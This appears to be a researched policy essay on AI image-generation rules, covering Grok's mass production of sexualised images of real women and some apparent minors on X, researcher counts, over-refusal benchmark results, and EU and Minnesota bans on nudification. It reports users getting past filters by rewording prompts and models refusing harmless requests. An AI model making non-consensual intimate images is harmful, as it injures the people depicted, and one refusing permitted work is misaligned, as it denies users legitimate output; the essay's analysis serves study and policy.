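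xAI moved from general wording to a specific ban. In January 2025 the xAI policy forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", and a picture that puts a real woman in a bikini is arguably not pornography. A year later, after users had made Grok undress people in photographs on a large scale, the company said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing "such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The policy of August 2026 keeps the old clause and adds one against "undressing or nudifying real persons". The new clause names an act, so users and reviewers have much less to argue about.

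On 7 July 2026, Meta launched an image model called Muse Image, with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that the people depicted received no notice and had to opt out if they objected. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta dropped it on 10 July, after complaints from users and from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). OpenAI had faced the same question of whether failing to opt out counts as consent nine months earlier, over cartoon characters.

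A single company can change a rule much faster than an industry can. Hollywood took 26 years to remove its ban on interracial couples. But rapid change also leaves users with little settled practice to go by. Providers conceded most quickly to film companies, a famous person's estate and users backed by a union.

In August 2026, Google's policy was still dated 17 December 2024. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google described this latest rewrite as simpler language with no new rules. OpenAI's changes of November 2026 mostly concern other subjects, and its policy now devotes far more text to training rival models on OpenAI's outputs than to intimate images. The brewers' code also had rules that protected the trade's interests.

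### Joint pledges

In April 2024 ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the open-weight provider Stability AI, signed a set of child-safety principles drawn up by Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. They agreed to keep child abuse material out of training data, test whether their models could produce it, release models only after checking them for this risk, and publish their progress. Midjourney and xAI were not among the ten, and Black Forest Labs had not yet launched.

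That September the White House announced commitments on image-based sexual abuse from Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages used for training. All six promised to source data responsibly. All except Common Crawl also promised to test their models against such abuse and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Under that wording, a company could presumably keep the nude images by deciding that its model's purpose justifies it.

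Twenty companies had signed a third pledge in February 2024, against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. All three pledges resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than the Television Code, because a company that breaks them faces no fine and has no seal to lose. They also concern how companies build and test models, and contain very little about which pictures users may request.

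### Shared standards and outside reviewers

Providers do share a certification scheme, the C2PA conformance programme, in which OpenAI takes part. The programme slightly resembles the broadcasters' Seal of Good Practice, but it certifies only that a product correctly records the origin of its files, so a picture that breaks the rules in the table above can still carry a valid C2PA record.

Black Forest Labs is also a member of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and helps companies block them. The foundation helped the company filter its training data, but it doesn't deal with most of what usage policies cover. Cinder tested the models themselves before each release, much as Breen reviewed scripts before films came out. But Black Forest Labs chose the tester, set the questions and decided whether to release the model, whereas a studio could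 not release a film that Breen's office had rejected.

Meta set up a more independent outside body, the Oversight Board, to hear appeals about posts on its platforms. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), the board overruled Meta's decision to leave up an Instagram video that impersonated a woman, and called for better protection of people who are not public figures. The board's power covers posts on Meta's platforms, so it can have a video removed while people keep using the model that made it.

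## Where have the providers' own policies failed?

The best-documented failure of an image policy happened on X, which has the same owner as the Grok chatbot. Since December 2024, X users had been able to call on Grok in public conversations and get public replies. According to TechSpot, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material in August 2025. xAI's policy forbade depicting people "in a pornographic manner". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

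### From a new feature to a ban on bikinis

In late December 2025, X began letting users alter photographs on the site by telling Grok what to change. Until then, someone who wanted a fake nude of a colleague had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the picture in private and post it somewhere else. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that Grok reduced these steps to one, because its reply was already a public post.

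On 31 December Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests surged. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and some of the photographs showed children.

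The Grok account soon posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 3 January 2026). A chatbot writes the replies on that account, so it is hard to know whether the post reflected a decision by anyone at xAI.

X then restricted the feature twice. On 8 January it limited image-making on the site to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of pictures, but subscribers could still use the feature to undress people in images (Futurism, 2026). On 14 January, the date Newswav gives, X added technical restrictions and said Grok's account would no longer make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Grok mostly stopped producing bikini images but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

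Neither step covered Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes pictures from there as far more explicit than those on X, with full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding material from Grok's image tool that appeared to show minors. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on the website.

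### How many pictures?

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), produced for AI Forensics, was the first large count. Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images, used a Google model to identify those showing a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and checked 100 by hand. The New York Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to classify whether the images were sexual, and its reporters reviewed a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued over earlier research on X, took a random sample of 20,000 images. Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, began collecting data a month after the restrictions.

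| Count | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Intimate images of real people that a user had explicitly requested | About 3% of conversations with images |

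The three winter counts are closer than they seem. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, so about 43% of his images showed women dressed that way, close to the Times's 41%. The campaign group's figure is higher partly because the group also counted men, children and sexual poses.

None of the three counts measured consent. The campaign group's definition of sexualised pictures includes swimwear, so it would cover a user's own beach photograph or a picture of an invented woman in a bikini. The number made without consent must therefore be lower than the group's estimate of three million, though it is probably still very large.

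The figures for children rest on much less evidence. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that the campaign group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000 among 4.6 million images. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of the range as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised picture meets the legal definition. Bouchaud checked by hand the pictures of people who seemed to be 18 or younger and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young, and even that number is a grave failure.

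### Which clause covered a bikini?

xAI's policy banned explicit images but barely addressed suggestive ones, so it arguably didn't cover images of people in bikinis. Hollywood's reviewers often made the same distinction deliberately, but they did so to protect audiences.

Grok's pictures on X harmed the people they depicted, even though everyone could see that Grok had made them in reply to a public request. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote to Grok. Some pictures were cruel without being erotic, and a rule against pornography is poorly suited to those. For example, Indicator reports that Grok put a bikini on the body of a woman whom an immigration agent had just killed in Minneapolis.

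Three rules that providers have used lead to different decisions about the same photographs. In the first three rows, the woman has not agreed to the change.

| Altered photograph | xAI policy, 2025: nothing "pornographic" | X, January 2026: no revealing clothing | OpenAI, July 2025: explicit consent for edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman made nude | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Woman put in a bikini | Arguable | Forbidden | Forbidden |
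| Woman fully dressed, in a sexual pose | Arguable | Not covered | Forbidden |
| User's own beach photo, new background | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

OpenAI's rule gives the most sensible answers, but a reviewer can't see consent in a picture. X was unusually well placed to check it. Bouchaud found that 95% of all posts calling on Grok, not only those requesting images, were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original post's author. X could have refused to alter a photograph unless the request came from the account that had posted it. That would have blocked some harmless jokes, and a determined user could have reposted someone else's photograph, but nobody would have had to decide whether a leotard is revealing. According to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, a coalition of attorneys general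 asked for something similar in January: that all X users be able to control whether Grok could edit their content.

### After the restrictions

The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics. This is the best evidence that the restrictions on X worked, because AI Forensics had also measured the share two weeks earlier. The share had already dropped by the time X added its second restriction, so X may have begun filtering before announcing it, or many people making these images may not have wanted to pay.

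The Delft study measured how much abuse remained. The researchers checked Grok's public replies at random times for five weeks and collected two million conversations, of which 50,041 contained an image they could still retrieve. An AI model compared each request with the original photograph and the result, and flagged 2,643 conversations. One researcher reviewed these and confirmed 1,526 as abusive. That is 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users said they were the person pictured and so may have consented. Another 1,436 conversations had lost their images, perhaps because X had removed them. Even if all of these had been abusive, the share would have been under 6%.

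The drop from 65% to 3% overstates the improvement because the Delft team counted only explicit requests for intimate pictures of real people. But people were also making far fewer pictures. At least a quarter of the posts calling on Grok in late December asked for an image, while only 2.5% of the conversations the Delft team collected contained one.

Most of the successful requests were for pictures that X had said Grok would no longer make. Users asked for more revealing clothes in 60% of the confirmed cases, a sexualised outfit in 54%, and the removal of clothing or more nudity in 42%. These categories overlap. Only 5% of the cases involved a specific request for swimwear, so the filter may have blocked bikinis, X's own example, more reliably than other revealing clothes. Users asked for a different pose or camera angle in 20% of cases. X's wording didn't cover these changes, whereas the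 American broadcasters had rules for both movement and camera angle. Fontana and colleagues argue that safeguards need to consider the whole exchange, including the original photograph and all the edits so far, because each small change can look innocent on its own.

The confirmed cases of abuse came from 839 accounts, and nine of those accounts produced a fifth of the cases. All of this happened in public, so X could have noticeably reduced the abuse by closing those nine accounts, even without improving its filter.

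### Eleven months of investigations

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained why it was investigating X but not xAI. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers what users share with one another and what they find through search. If a chatbot makes a picture for one user without searching the internet, the Act generally covers the picture only if it is pornographic, and then requires only age checks. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's own website and app, which were producing the most explicit pictures. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into both companies on 3 February.

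Ofcom also announced that its researchers would test Grok on X from their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). The October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives no figures from those tests. By then, Ofcom had found that accounts that had not proved their age could access some age-restricted pornography on X. X had fixed this, and Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom had not yet made even a provisional finding. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

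The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January and had not announced a decision when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) reports that the suits rely on consumer protection law. Such a suit can depend on whether the company told the truth about its safeguards, so the states may not have to argue about whether pictures of women in bikinis or underwear are "intimate". That is doubtful under the federal law against publishing "intimate" images without consent, which is usually read as covering nudity, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

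The company blames its users. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) quotes its statement that people who tried to make sexual material of minors were breaking its terms and "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". In July it sued one of them. Indirect wording can weaken any provider's filters, and some users surely tried it. But Bouchaud found that Grok carried out plainly worded requests to sexualise photographs that teenagers had posted of themselves, so the users who made those requests broke the rules but hardly needed to circumvent any safeguards.

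### Refusing harmless pictures

A policy also fails when the model refuses to make pictures that the policy allows. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,800 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a request for a tutorial on blowing up buildings in the video game Minecraft. It also includes a harmful version of nearly every prompt. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture.

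| System | Refused harmless prompts | Safe response to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2% | 20% |
| DALL-E 3, developers' version | 19% | 67% |
| Imagen 3 | 29% | 58% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 36% | 62% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 52% | 83% |

Systems that were safer on harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. Cheng and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 through both OpenAI's chatbot and its service for developers, and the chatbot refused almost three times as many harmless prompts. They suspect that OpenAI applied stricter filters for the general public. If so, over-refusal depends at least as much on a company's decisions as on its model's capabilities.

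These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen, because a language model wrote the prompts and the researchers kept those that another AI model tended to refuse. Newer systems have since replaced all the ones tested, so the table is better evidence of the trade-off than of how any current product behaves. The nine categories also don't list medicine, history or art separately, though an anatomy lesson or a painting of a massacre would probably trigger the same filters.

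The errors followed from what each filter examined. FLUX, which checked the finished picture, refused 87% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 10% of the harmful prompts about people's private information. A filter can recognise blood in a picture, but somebody's address looks like any other text. FLUX and ChatGPT refused more of the harmless prompts about crime than of the harmful ones. For example, they refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a realistic version.

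The researchers also had another model rewrite the refused prompts in safer language. ChatGPT's refusal rate for harmless crime prompts fell from 74% to 3%, but fewer than half of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) put 512 lawful but controversial text requests to eight chatbots and found that outright refusals had become rare, an improvement on earlier results. They ranked Grok 4 first for openness, two months before the undressing began. The ranking may still have been right, because a company can allow political argument and still refuse to undress people. But an audit that measures only refusals can't detect a missing safeguard.

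### What do companies publish about their own enforcement?

EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle read X's three reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk, although it was part of the site. One report called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". A company that chooses the scope of its own assessment can leave out the riskiest part, much as the alcohol companies' best compliance figures covered only the placement of advertisements.

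American law also requires companies to report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to Dupré, the center said that more than 90% of xAI's reports were useless because they lacked key information. Counting the reports would therefore overstate the company's diligence.

OpenAI's reports on its image models are more informative because they give failure rates. But OpenAI's rate of about 1% can't be compared with the Delft study's 3%, because the first comes from prompts designed to provoke forbidden pictures and the second from users' actual requests. The Delft figure also excludes every request that Grok refused.

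In a document for investors before its stock market listing, SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. This may be the plainest official admission that Grok was a problem.

### What outsiders can't count

Every count of Grok's images covers only those it posted publicly on X. Michigan Public (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that a Wyoming woman's stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images, more than four times the number of cases the Delft team confirmed in five weeks. If the allegation is true and he made the images in private, none of them are in those counts.

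Researchers also need access to posts, even public ones. The Delft team used ten accounts created for the purpose and limited how often they requested data. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual images on the site. Pictures that users or moderators delete are usually gone before anyone can study them, so researchers who arrive late will underestimate the abuse on a platform that removes it quickly.

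Open-weight models are harder still to study, because a person who runs one at home leaves no record with the provider. Researchers can only look for pictures that people later publish. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members, 46 of them women, are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. They found manipulated sexual images still online for only eight of the 50, all women. Another 22 had pages that put links to nudification tools beside their names, biographies or portraits, and many of the rest appeared only in leftover search results.

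Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites, which EU law regulates less strictly than the largest platforms. Their method can't find pictures shared in private chats, and it works poorly for people who aren't famous, because a researcher needs a name to search for. A picture on one of these sites also doesn't usually show which model made it, so researchers can't tell from such a search whether a provider's filter failed or the model had no filter.

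## Which depictions has the law now taken out of providers' hands?

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. A general-purpose image model is exempt only if its provider has taken adequate steps to prevent this material. Most providers' policies already forbade it, but a provider that fails to prevent it can now be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. Before the ban, according to Euronews (2026), the EU mainly treated nudification as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and had no single law against it. Minnesota passed a broader ban on nudification tools a few months earlier, but a federal appeals court has put that law on hold.

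### What the EU banned

The ban is part of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Much of the regulation eases companies' obligations, for example by postponing the rules for high-risk systems, but the ban adds two items to Article 5, the list of AI practices that the EU forbids outright. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) traces the ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament and says Grok drew the most public attention to the problem.

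One of the new items covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. This is lawful only if the person gives "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular use of AI. An actress's agreement to a nude scene in a film therefore does not cover an AI-generated sex scene.

The other item covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. The definition includes sexual images of people who merely appear to be children and realistic ones of children who do not exist. Consent makes no difference. The only exception is for people who have a lawful reason under national law, such as police investigators or people testing whether a system complies with the ban.

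EU legislators attach numbered reasons, called recitals, to their laws. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces them in full, and recital 12 provides most of the ban's definition. It lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It also says that "realistic" refers to the person and not to the setting, so the ban covers a credible picture of a naked politician on the moon but not a cartoon of the same politician in a bathroom.

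In the older codes' terms, this is a ban on depicting something, with an exception for consent, and a reviewer can't tell from the picture whether the person shown consented.

### Who breaks the law?

The EU bans systems and uses of systems. A single illegal-looking picture therefore doesn't prove that the provider of the model broke the law.

A provider is in breach if it offers a system intended to make the forbidden material, such as a website that exists to undress people in images. A provider of a general-purpose model is in breach only if the material is both a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and one that the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent reliably and to correct once someone observes or reports misuse. If a model produces a nude picture of a real person once and nobody can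 reproduce it, the provider has probably not broken the law. If anyone can get the same result with a plain request, whether the provider is in breach depends on its safeguards.

Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who asks for a holiday picture and unexpectedly gets a nude one has not broken this rule, though the provider may have.

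The rule is less clear about which users it covers. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that private individuals may no longer use AI to make such pictures. This is doubtful, because the rule applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of that term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The new regulation did not change that definition. A man who uses AI to undress his neighbour in a photograph for his own amusement may therefore fall outside the AI Act, while a business that does it for a customer does not. National criminal law may still apply to him. An EU directive of 2024 requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to make sexual deepfakes and publish them without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm, but that requirement does not cover a picture he keeps to himself.

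### Fines and regulators

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The higher figure applies to most companies, but Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small and medium-sized firms face the lower one. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, while a nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could be fined no more than €70,000, which it might accept as a cost of doing business. Authorities can also take a product off the EU market, which is the more serious threat to such a site if they can find out who runs it.

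The Commission's AI Office oversees systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that are part of the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most others. So the AI Office would deal with Grok, while a national regulator such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur would deal with an anonymous website that runs somebody else's open-weight model. Köver reports that the German agency has received more than 40 new positions for its work on the AI Act. People can complain to these authorities or go straight to court.

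The EU ban applies to the system that makes the picture, whether or not anyone shares the picture. It therefore covers pictures made on Grok's own website, which were outside Ofcom's powers in Britain.

### Safeguards borrowed from the providers

Recital 12 lists examples of adequate safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, controls on prompts and outputs, filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a procedure for acting on reports. Companies such as OpenAI and Black Forest Labs were already doing nearly all of this. The EU has adopted the AI providers' methods but written its own definition of what those methods must prevent, whereas the US government adopted the radio industry's own rules in 1933.

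The recital treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. This standard rises as leading providers improve their filters, so a company that keeps its old one may fall out of compliance. That suits a technology that changes every few months better than a fixed list of safeguards would.

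It also makes the law hard to apply. A regulator can only know the state of the art if companies disclose how well their safeguards work, and Black Forest Labs published its failure rates only relative to a competitor's. The law doesn't set an acceptable failure rate either. OpenAI's failure rate of about one in 170 for sexual prompts might count as reliable prevention, since the company designed the prompts to get past its filters, or it might not, given how many pictures people make with its tools. A regulator can cite the article, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while a provider can cite the recital, which accepts a sufficient reduction.

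The recital is firmer about users who try to get round the safeguards. Providers have to account for such attempts, as long as they take no significant technical modification. Rewording a prompt surely doesn't count as one. According to Köver, OpenAI and Google block requests to show someone naked, but people can circumvent the blocks. A provider in that position can't simply blame its users, as xAI did in January, and has to act once it learns of a workaround that succeeds.

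A provider that lets through too many nude pictures of real people risks a fine, but the law does not penalise excessive refusal. A provider that refuses to draw swimwear catalogues or anatomical diagrams loses only some customers. Recital 12 specifically protects try-on tools for clothes and medical uses such as mammograms, but a filter that detects bare skin won't recognise those exceptions, and a cautious company may decide not to accommodate them.

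A separate rule also requires providers of generative AI in the EU to mark its output in a form that software can read, which OpenAI was already doing voluntarily. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### Four pictures

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague and, without her consent, asks an image model to show her naked. If the result is realistic, this is the central case the ban addresses. The ban applies even if the body in the picture is not really hers, because recital 12 covers depictions that don't match the person's actual appearance. A website that advertises this service breaks the law by offering it. The provider of a general chatbot breaks the law if such pictures are foreseeable and reproducible and its safeguards are inadequate.

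The user then asks for the same colleague in a bikini. Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people as long as no intimate parts are visible and the person isn't taking part in sexually explicit activities. An ordinary bikini passes this test. A thong might not, because it exposes most of the buttocks, and transparent fabric probably doesn't if a nipple shows through. Reviewers therefore have to examine clothing, as Hollywood's reviewers did.

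This is surprising for a law that got so much of its publicity from Grok, since a large share of the pictures that researchers counted in January would apparently still be lawful under the AI Act. The drafters had a reason for this limit, because shops use much the same technology to let customers see themselves in swimwear. But a woman may also feel humiliated when a stranger alters her photograph to put her in a bikini. She would have to rely on the provider's own policy or on national laws about privacy and the use of a person's image, which the regulation leaves in place.

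If the user next asks for a picture of a nude woman who does not exist, the ban on intimate images doesn't apply, because she isn't an identifiable person. If she looks like a child, the ban on child abuse material may apply, and it has no exception for invented people, so the provider has to judge her apparent age. It is not entirely clear whether the ban on intimate images applies when a picture made from a written description resembles a real actress, because the regulation does not specify who has to be able to recognise her, or how easily.

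Finally, the user uploads an existing nude photograph of an adult and asks for a beach in the background. The law doesn't count this as manipulation, because the change neither exposes more of any intimate part nor alters the nature of any sexual activity. Recital 12's examples of permitted changes include a new background, an added heading, and more contrast or brightness. The exception covers even cruel changes, such as an insulting caption, but it does not apply to images of children.

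The exception has a gap when a user puts one woman's face on another woman's nude body. The body is no more exposed than before, so a lawyer might argue that nobody has manipulated anything. A court would probably reject that argument because the result is a new intimate image of the woman whose face it shows, but the drafters could have ruled the argument out in a few words.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines could settle some of these cases, although only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

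### What about downloaded models?

The AI Act treats open-source software more leniently in some respects, but Alexandersson notes that Article 5's bans still apply to it. Anyone who adapts an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX to undress people, and offers the result to others, counts as the provider of a new system and is responsible for it. Köver adds that this includes people who remove a model's safeguards.

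The responsibility of the company that released the original model is harder to work out. The ban covers AI "systems", and a file of model weights does nothing until someone adds the software to run it, so Alexandersson doubts that distributing weights alone is covered. Even if it is, the company can argue that its model produces forbidden pictures only after a significant technical modification. Retraining a model over several weeks would surely qualify, but a user can also download and install a ready-made add-on file in minutes, and the regulation doesn't specify whether that is significant.

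Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, warned legislators not to hold open-source developers liable for every possible misuse of their models. It feared that this would hamper research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The drafters seem to have accepted this argument. Under Recital 12, which explicitly mentions open-source releases, corrective measures should be reasonable given how a company distributes its system. A company that can't recall copies already downloaded therefore doesn't have to, but it might reasonably have to put better safeguards in its next version. In practice, regulators have about as little control over people who run a model at home as they did before.

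### Minnesota's broader ban

Minnesota has enacted the first outright ban on nudification tools in the United States. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1, according to *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The governor signed it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* (Minnesota Legislature) prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them.

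To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it depicts an intimate part "not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable person. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual. A reviewer who has both images can compare them, which is easier than judging whether an image is pornographic. The definition is much less clear when a user types a description and uploads no image, because there may be no original to compare.

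The legislators took their list of intimate parts from the state's law on sex crimes. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) lists the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being". The list was written for cases of unwanted touching, where including the inner thigh makes sense. In a law about pictures, the same list includes body parts that much swimwear and some gym clothes expose.

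| Picture | EU ban | Minnesota's law, now on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Real person undressed without consent | Covered | Covered |
| Real person undressed with consent | Not covered | Covered |
| Office photograph altered to show a bikini | Usually not covered | Probably covered |
| Invented adult, nude | Not covered | Not covered |
| Adult's nude photograph with a new background | Not covered | Not covered |

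The text of Minnesota's law has no exception for consent, so a woman could not lawfully use an app to make a realistic nude picture of herself. It also has no defence for providers with good safeguards, so a company that blocks 99.9% of such requests is still liable for the rest, unless a court decides that a provider doesn't "allow" what it has tried hard to prevent. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a thousand uses could in theory cost $500 million. People shown in the pictures can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

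The law exempts tools that require a user's "technical skill". Davis and Pampuch (2026), in *Nudification technology*, summarise this for the legislature as a substantial application of technological or artistic skill by a human who directs and controls the output. The exemption presumably protects ordinary photo-editing software, although skilled people have long used such software to fake nude pictures that can be just as harmful. It may also protect some open-weight models, since setting one up at home can take considerable skill.

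Minnesota's law also forbids anyone to advertise or promote a nudification tool, while the EU's new ban does not mention advertising.

### xAI goes to court

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. The company argued that the law restricts speech according to its content and covers far too much of it, in breach of the First Amendment.

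xAI's best example is a joke, an AI-generated picture President Trump posted of himself, the vice president, some cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the reflecting pool at the Lincoln Memorial. In its complaint, quoted by News From The States, xAI argues that the picture depicts an intimate part, the breast, of the president and several others. Read literally, the statute supports this, because it refers to the breast of a human being and not only to women's breasts. Minnesota could reply that nobody would mistake an obvious joke for a photograph, but the test of realism is whether people would believe that the chest belongs to the man, and they might, even if they knew he had never been in the pool. The EU's drafters avoided this problem by specifying female breasts.

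A guest on MPR News (2026) thought the law's most important feature was that it applies even when the person depicted consents, and added that it covers satire of public officials. The law is probably most vulnerable on these two points. When an American court treats a law as restricting the content of speech, it usually asks whether the law goes further than necessary, and it is hard to see why protecting people from non-consensual pictures requires a ban on consensual ones. The guest also mentioned that in 2025 a court blocked much of a California law on deceptive election images on First Amendment grounds.

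xAI was fighting a law that partly matched its own stated policy. The company told the court that it already prohibits users from making nude deepfakes of people without their consent, and X had announced in January that Grok's account would no longer show real people in bikinis. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company whose filter fails to enforce its own policy can apologise and improve the filter, but under Minnesota's law each failure could cost $500,000. American broadcasters did the same in 1963, when they fought the FCC's attempt to turn their own limits on advertising into law.

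Federal judge Donovan Frank twice refused xAI's requests to block the law. On 31 July he declined to stop it from taking effect, because xAI had waited nearly three months after it was signed and then sought emergency relief with three days to go. In August the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September Frank refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. He again cited the delay, found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and thought the balance of interests heavily favoured the state. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional argument.

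xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis granted the injunction that Frank had refused, which puts the law on hold while the appeal continues (the court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). Judges who grant an injunction at this stage normally think that the party asking for it has a fair chance of winning, so the order is mildly good news for xAI. It is weak evidence about the Constitution, though, because neither court has yet explained whether a state may ban such a tool. There seems to have been no further ruling by early December.

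If the courts strike down the law, Minnesota could try again with one closer to the EU's, limited to pictures made without consent. American legislators have much less room than European ones to pass a law of this kind that the courts will uphold.

### Laws about publishing and making pictures

Other American laws mostly regulate what people do with images rather than the models that generate them. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law poses little risk to a provider whose model generates an image for one user and that doesn't publish it. According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind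 Law*, Texas and California have targeted the operators of nudification services, and Florida and Utah require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images on request.

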